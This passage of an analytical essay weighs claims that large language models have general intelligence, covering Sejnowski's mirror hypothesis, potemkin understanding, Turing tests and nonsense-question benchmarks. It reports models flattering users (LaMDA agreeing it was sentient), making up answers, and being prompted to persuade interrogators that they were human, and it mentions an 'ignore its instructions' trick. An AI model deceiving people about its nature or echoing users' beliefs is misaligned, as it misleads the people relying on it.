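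This reply relies on the machine's storage being limited, which is a fact about its insides. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that conversation alone could not rule it out. But his assumption is weak enough to hold for any machine smaller than the universe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can therefore keep their test for practical purposes if they admit that behavior is sufficient only given a physical limit on storage.

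The storage reply also rules out only memorization. BERT did well without understanding by using a cue that the test's designers had missed, which required no enormous table. Shieber has to assume that anything able to converse sensibly without exponential storage is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin denies this in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because Block had shown that an unintelligent system can give good answers, and LLMs now show that such a system can be small. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

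### What Marcus and Davis got right

Marcus wrote his October 2023 reply with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the bar, since earlier definitions of AGI required reliability, and reported that Shane Legg, who helped coin the term, agreed. They also questioned the benchmark evidence. GPT-4's exam results were hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams had been in its training data. Finally, they argued that a technology can have many uses without being intelligent. Graphics chips, for example, aren't AGI even though they were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training neural networks.

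Some of the failures they listed are now out of date. Marcus's nine-year-old could beat an LLM at five-digit multiplication, but a current model can get the answer by writing out the steps or running a line of code. They also doubted that AI could read and understand a full-length book, and thought LLMs were weak at planning. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof of about 15,000 pages, finding errors in the published arguments. The company's staff directed the agents, so this is better evidence about reading than about planning.

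Marcus and Davis also wrote that machines had yet to drive as well as an average adult. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that its driverless cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That result makes the example outdated, but it gives the *Noema* essay little support because Waymo built its system specifically for driving.

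Their complaint that models make things up is still valid. Even the four scholars who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had arrived said only that such errors were becoming less common. The demand for reliability has therefore held up better than many of the examples.

### Exams made for people

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also had doubts about exams. They write that when a person passes a well-constructed law exam, we assume the person is competent at related tasks that were not on it. Developers often tune a model to the exact kinds of questions in the exam, so the same inference may fail for the model. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also warn of a "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks the part. Fluent text can lead readers to take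 a model seriously in the same way.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why an exam can be valid for people but not for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

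They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example valid (1) or invalid (0), and write *f*\* for the correct one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* chosen so that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. Models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, and an exam made for people has no questions to catch those mistakes.

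Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time when writing an example of it and 40 percent when editing one. Their failure rate at recognizing examples was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 28 percent wrong answers. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

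In a second experiment, models wrote questions, answered them, and graded their own answers in a separate query. One question Claude wrote was how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Across the models, grades were inconsistent with answers about 31 percent of the time.

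The study is weaker as a comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they don't compare the models' failure rates with people's. Students can also recite a definition and then misapply it. In a further analysis, a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions about it correctly. Someone with a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly would meet that standard only about a third of the time.

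The models in that study are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer ones on 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be correct on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

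Single-try scores therefore still overstate what the best models can do reliably, though by much less than the 2025 results might suggest. Both teams found the problem by asking more questions, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend. But a test designer has to know how models tend to fail, and experience with human students is a poor guide to that.

### Open problems as a test

An unsolved mathematical problem avoids several of these difficulties. The answer can't be in the training data, and a proof checker isn't subject to the Chauncey Gardiner effect. The physicist David Deutsch believes that nobody can build truly creative AI without a theory of how general intelligence works. Replying to him in 2025, Agüera y Arcas wrote that no AI had yet extended human knowledge on its own, but that Deutsch's position would become "tenuous" once AI contributed to collective knowledge "in ways that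 are hard to deny".

That condition was met in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to the P ≠ NP problem. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called this the year's most important result in his field so far. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

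Earlier that year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, had discounted AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that the models were rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second point doesn't apply to VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. The first is harder to assess because human mathematicians also combine known techniques, so a critic would have to say what else a proof should contain.

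The proofs are strong evidence of mathematical understanding, and they count heavily against Deutsch's view because the developers had no agreed theory of general intelligence to build on. They are much weaker evidence of understanding in other domains. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), Melanie Mitchell asks how a system can beat people at advanced mathematics and still fail at some elementary-school problems. A person that good at advanced mathematics could almost certainly solve those problems.

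### What "already here" meant

Norvig later explained the essay's title in an interview for Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*. He dislikes the term AGI, which he thinks has no clear definition, and doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees it has arrived. He and Agüera y Arcas meant that the "G" (for "general") had arrived. Around 2022, developers went from writing programs for particular jobs to making programs that could do things their inventors had never thought of. If today's chatbots had appeared suddenly in 1990, he says, everyone would have called them AGI.

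This is a more modest claim than the title suggests, and it answers part of Marcus and Davis's complaint, because a system can be both general and unreliable. But Norvig also says the first chatbots, which produced one word after another without pausing to think, seemed to him more like an "artificial politician" than artificial intelligence. Models that try several approaches and criticize them before answering seem "much more like intelligence" to him. He is judging these systems partly by how they produce their answers, which is close to the kind of criticism he and Agüera y Arcas had rejected.

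Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend a similar conclusion more cautiously in the *Nature* Comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They hold that no single test is definitive but evidence accumulates, as it does when we judge other people. They look for breadth across domains and depth within them. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, then expert work such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad, and finally revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. They also criticize skeptics whose predictions of failure "retreat before each new success". The criticism is fair, but defenders who revise a test whenever an unconvincing system passes it can be just as hard to prove wrong.

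Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. He argues that we have no alternative explanation for human cognitive behavior, but we know that LLMs work by predicting tokens (words or pieces of words), and this explains what they do without appealing to understanding. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

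No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the brain would show that people don't understand anything either. The fact that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it found a particular proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* Comment, says that developers "do not understand why we were successful".

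Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently, one close to Schwitzgebel's mimicry argument. A quick look at an apple in a grocery store is usually enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it would not be if many people had been working hard to make imitation apples. We should be just as cautious about humanlike text from an LLM. But a shopper who suspected an imitation could still test the apple by biting it or cutting it open.

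## Sejnowski: how far a conversation reflects the person asking

In 2022 three people published conversations with LLMs and reached opposite verdicts. Sejnowski reprinted all three at the end of his paper and tried to explain why they disagreed so much about such similar systems.

In the first, from his essay for *The Economist*, Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA about three children in a kindergarten playground. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion with a quick glance at Ramesh, Mateo squishes it in his fist, and Ramesh seems grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested that Lucy may feel slighted, and that Ramesh may be pleased she is learning that Mateo isn't always a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas was impressed because the answer concerns what one child feels about what another has learned about a third.

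In the same magazine on the same day, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", saying that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He and his colleague David Bender had asked it absurd questions. It answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on October 13, 2017.

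The third interviewer was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided that LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had told him that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. Google suspended him after he went to the press, and later fired him.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern social reasoning, common sense and sentience, and a system could have one without the others. Hofstadter also put his questions to a different model than the other two interviewers did. But Sejnowski thought much of the disagreement came from what the interviewers had said to the models.

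### Permission to say "nonsense"

Sejnowski uses "priming" to mean the text a model receives before the questions, which most people now call a prompt. To see how much it mattered, he put two of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 again. The first prompt said only that GPT-3 was a highly intelligent question-answering bot. GPT-3 correctly said that the 1992 Olympics were held in Barcelona. It then said that the record for walking across the English Channel was 10 hours and 33 minutes, and that the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time in 1978.

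Sejnowski then added a sentence telling the bot to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 still answered "Barcelona" but rejected the other two questions. In a third prompt he also asked for reasons, and GPT-3 explained that asking how many angels fit on a pin presupposes that angels are physical beings that take up space. A fourth prompt allowed counterfactual questions, and GPT-3 answered that there would be nine planets if Pluto were one, and that Pluto could become one if the criteria changed. Sejnowski concluded that the complaint may reveal more about Hofstadter's "naïve priming" than about LLMs. If a person had given the answers Hofstadter got, we might think they were playing along with the joke.

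The experiment shows that Hofstadter had underestimated GPT-3, which could tell some absurd questions from a sensible one when prompted to. But the experiment was very small, and GPT-3 also rejected a reasonable question. When Sejnowski asked how tall an ant is, it called the question nonsense because ants come in a variety of sizes. His prompt did mention questions with "no clear answer", but most people would say a few millimeters. The prompt may have made GPT-3 more likely to reject any question, so a proper test has to count how many good questions a model rejects as well as how many bad ones.

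Sejnowski also blames Hofstadter for priming GPT-3 with a series of nonsensical questions. But in Sejnowski's own first dialogue, GPT-3 invented a record when asked about walking across the Channel right after an ordinary question about the Olympics. It made things up without that priming and needed a warning to stop. Part of Hofstadter's complaint still holds, because someone who knows what walking is doesn't need the warning.

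### Mirroring beliefs and mirroring ability

These cases led Sejnowski to the mirror hypothesis, that an LLM's apparent intelligence may really be a reflection of the interviewer's. In a Turing test, a person tests a machine. If the hypothesis is right, a conversation with an LLM also tests the person, so he calls it a reverse Turing test. He proposed checking this formally by having human raters score the intelligence of the interviewer and the model. If the hypothesis is right, the two scores should be highly correlated.

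In its press release about the paper, *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), the Salk Institute says the chatbot itself must determine how well the interviewer exhibits human intelligence. The paper doesn't require this, because a model can reflect the interviewer's intelligence without judging it.

Sejnowski's hypothesis covers two kinds of mirroring, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is mirroring of beliefs. Lemoine began by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. Sejnowski asks whether this should surprise anyone. He compares LLMs to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter books, which shows people what they most desire but gives them neither knowledge nor truth. Researchers now call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy.

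One way to test Sejnowski's explanation would be to open the same conversation with the opposite assumption, that LaMDA would like people to know it was *not* sentient. His paper doesn't include that comparison, but his explanation is plausible enough to make LaMDA's statements about itself nearly worthless as evidence. The explanation can also be too easy to apply. Sejnowski ends with GPT-3's reply to a group of philosophers. According to the reply, GPT-3 understands things but has no conscience or independent thought. Sejnowski says it was mirroring the philosophers. But if a group holds a range of views, almost any reply will match somebody's, so testing the mirror hypothesis requires predicting the reply in advance.

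The claim that a model mirrors the questioner's ability matters more for behavioral tests, and it has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a model displays no more intelligence than the questioner brings to the conversation. Sejnowski provides a counterexample. He gave GPT-3 the abstract of a technical paper he had co-written about synapses and asked for a summary that a second-grader could follow. The summary missed some subtleties, but he judged it much better than he could have written. GPT-3 may owe that skill to the people who wrote its training data, but in that case it was mirroring them rather than Sejnowski. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are even harder for the strong version to explain, because nobody who asked for them could have supplied the answer.

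The weak version of the claim is that better questions get better answers. This is probably true, but it is also true of people. Sejnowski points out that tennis and chess players play better against stronger opponents, and nobody infers from this that the weaker player has no ability. So even a high correlation in his proposed test would not show how much intelligence the model has of its own.

The test also needs to specify whether raters score the person or only the questions. Sejnowski invites readers to score the three interviews informally and "connect the dots". Hofstadter is a Pulitzer Prize winner, yet GPT-3 looked more foolish in his interview than the models did in the other two. His interview counts against the hypothesis if raters score the person, but fits it if they score only the questions. Even then, asking foolish questions on purpose can be a clever way to examine something.

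### A million conversations

The closest thing to a large-scale version of Sejnowski's test is in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, for which Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analyzed a million conversations that people had with Anthropic's model Claude during one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand each user's prompts, and how many to understand the replies. Places with higher averages for prompts also tended to have higher averages for replies. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 49 US states and Washington, D.C., where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

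The result fits the mirror hypothesis, but it would also appear if Claude's replies did not depend on who was asking. Prompts and replies about software both averaged 13.8 years of education, while those about everyday personal matters averaged 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for replies. Suppose conversations on each topic had exactly those scores, whoever was asking. A country where 80 percent of conversations were about software and the rest about personal matters would average about 12.9 years for both prompts and replies. A country with 20 percent about software would average 10.0 for prompts and 10.3 for replies. Prompt and reply scores would rise together across countries simply because some countries had more conversations on the harder topic.

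Averages can also hide what happens in single conversations. In the same report, countries with more educated prompts had lower rates of task success, while US states with more educated prompts had higher ones. The relationship among states disappeared when Appel and colleagues controlled for other factors. Claude also rated both the prompts and its own replies, and Appel and colleagues trust its ratings to be right in direction but not exact.

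Finally, prose can be difficult without being intelligent. Claude judged that it succeeded at 70 percent of tasks on its website whose prompts required less than a high school education, and 66 percent of those at college level. The more sophisticated prompts got more sophisticated replies but succeeded slightly less often, presumably because the tasks were harder. A better test of Sejnowski's idea would have experts and novices ask for help with the same problem, then check whose answers were correct.

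### Who gets credit for the prompt?

In the Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2025, different people wrote the prompts and asked the questions, two roles that the mirror hypothesis tends to merge. Jones and Bergen prompted every model to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some models also got the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, rarely writes more than a few words and doesn't pretend to know much. The interrogators, who were students or paid online participants, never saw these instructions.

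| Model and interrogators | Judged human without the persona | Judged human with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, students | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5, online participants | 42% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1, students | 26% | 45% |
| LLaMa-3.1, online participants | 47% | 65% |

For GPT-4.5, a few paragraphs of instructions made far more difference than the choice of interrogators. For Meta's LLaMa, the two mattered about equally. The students may have been harder to fool because they could ask about things they shared with the other students, such as lunch spots on campus. The comparison between groups isn't exact, because the human competitors and parts of the prompts also differed.

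These results support Sejnowski's claim that LLMs can take on almost any persona, but the models mostly reflected the person who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen ask whether that person deserves the credit and call this "a distinction without a difference". They argue that ELIZA's performance also came from its programmer, and that developers could train the persona into a model permanently. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the whole system passes. But the prompt's writer also didn't know what the interrogators would ask. Somebody had written every reply in advance for Block's imaginary machine, while here the prompt supplied only a manner of speaking and the model had to come up with the replies.

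The persona helped partly by making the model look less knowledgeable. Interrogators made some of their most accurate judgments when they noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how prompting affects humanlikeness, but little about how it affects intelligence.

It also gives some support to Hofstadter's way of asking questions. He had complained that people give GPT-3 "easy slow pitches" instead of curveballs. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games, but those who said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a trick such as telling it to ignore its instructions, were the most likely to identify the human.

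### Nonsense questions since GPT-3

Peter Gostev has turned Hofstadter's game into a benchmark called BullshitBench. It contains 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Arena, which compares AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting from about early 2026. The share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each clearly rejected 48 percent.

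The mirror hypothesis can't explain that range, because every model received the same questions. The differences must come mainly from the models and how their developers trained them. Arena suggests that detecting nonsense is a trainable skill and doesn't simply follow from size or more reasoning. In several model families, extra reasoning made the results worse, possibly because training had rewarded the models for solving whatever problem they received. *PhantomBench* (2026) similarly reports that larger models and reasoning models often did no better than smaller ones on questions about made-up concepts.

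The scores should be read with care, because the three models that judged the answers, including the top-scoring Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed only about 80 percent of the time. A model with a low score can also have partly recognized the nonsense. In *BullshitBench v2*, the later results that Gostev posts online as petergpt, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 questions but partly challenged another 39. And answering an odd question isn't always a mistake. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) found that many sentences in collections of supposed nonsense make perfect sense to human raters. Even Hofstadter's question about walking across the Channel might be about the tunnel.

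Other researchers have put the same questions to different models, a control that Sejnowski's experiment lacked. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69 percent of 110 questions with false premises, while refusing fewer than 1 percent of 150 answerable ones. Gemma, a comparable model, made up answers to about 26 percent of the false-premise questions. Since both models got the same questions, the fault clearly lay in the first model.

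Sejnowski's warning seemed to bring out hidden knowledge, but a direct question doesn't always do so. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rest on a false assumption. Five models answered both kinds equally fluently. When the researchers asked outright whether the premises were sound, even the best models mostly said they were. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and unsound ones 0.84. That model is small, and false assumptions in real questions are subtler than a bridge crossing Egypt. Still, a critic can't always assume that a model is "playing along" when it accepts nonsense, because sometimes it can't tell that the premise is false.

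### Seven things Sejnowski thought were missing

An LLM in 2022 had little except the current conversation to guide it, which is one reason it could seem to mirror the person asking. Sejnowski listed seven additions, modeled on the brain, that would move LLMs toward what he called artificial general autonomy, the ability to act and survive independently in the world.

| Addition | Progress since 2022 |
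|---|---|
| Goals and motivation, learned through rewards | Partial: developers train models with rewards, but people still set most of the goals |
| Long-term memory of new experiences | Partial: some chatbots keep information between conversations |
| Continuity in long dialogues | Substantial: models can work with far longer inputs |
| Direct sensory experience | Partial: many models take in images, sound or video |
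| A body | Limited: some robots use LLMs, but ordinary chatbots have no body |
| Less dependence on curated data and programmers | Limited: developers still choose the data and correct the models |
| A longer "childhood" of gradual development | Little: training has stages, but nothing like the slow maturing of a brain |

Appel and colleagues list persistent memory among the changes to Claude in late 2025. Sejnowski had hoped for something closer to the hippocampus, the part of the brain that lets people form lasting memories and keep learning. For long inputs, Willison (2025) quotes a technical report on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and video. The model located a single inserted frame every time in videos of up to 30 minutes, and 99.5 percent of the time in videos of about two hours. This is good evidence that the model can access a long input, though finding one frame is easier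 than keeping track of a long conversation.

These additions could have opposite effects on the mirror. Training with rewards for correct answers could weaken it by rewarding a model for contradicting a user who is wrong. Memory could strengthen it, because a chatbot that remembers a user's opinions has more of them to reflect.

### Second thoughts

In the Salk Institute's press release, Sejnowski said that when he talks to ChatGPT, it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back. He also compared chatbots to bicycles, which are wonderful for people who can ride them but lead to crashes for people who can't. In his 2024 book *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, he again raised the possibility that the intelligence people see in LLMs is a reflection of the interviewer's own.

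Hofstadter changed his mind much more. A year after calling GPT-3 clueless, he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that people who think everything ChatGPT produces is inherently meaningless hold a "misleading and misled opinion". His reason, which Kim records in *Doug Hofstadter*, goes back to a program he wrote in the 1960s that strung words together at random. Its words had no meaning because they didn't track anything in the world. But when a system uses words coherently and consistently over a long time, in ways that correspond to real things, he thinks one has to start assigning meaning to them. He argued that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knows where on it we are.

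Hofstadter expected AI to eclipse humanity, perhaps within five years and perhaps within twenty, and the prospect terrified him. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He still noticed nonsense, and told Kim about a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. Soon afterwards, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know only text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world.

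Hofstadter said that the nonsense was becoming rarer and that much of the rest was "totally coherent and believable and sensible". He did not say that he had learned to write better prompts. He was judging how the models behave over many conversations, and he reached that judgment against his own wishes. If the models had only reflected his hopes, they would have continued to seem clueless to him.
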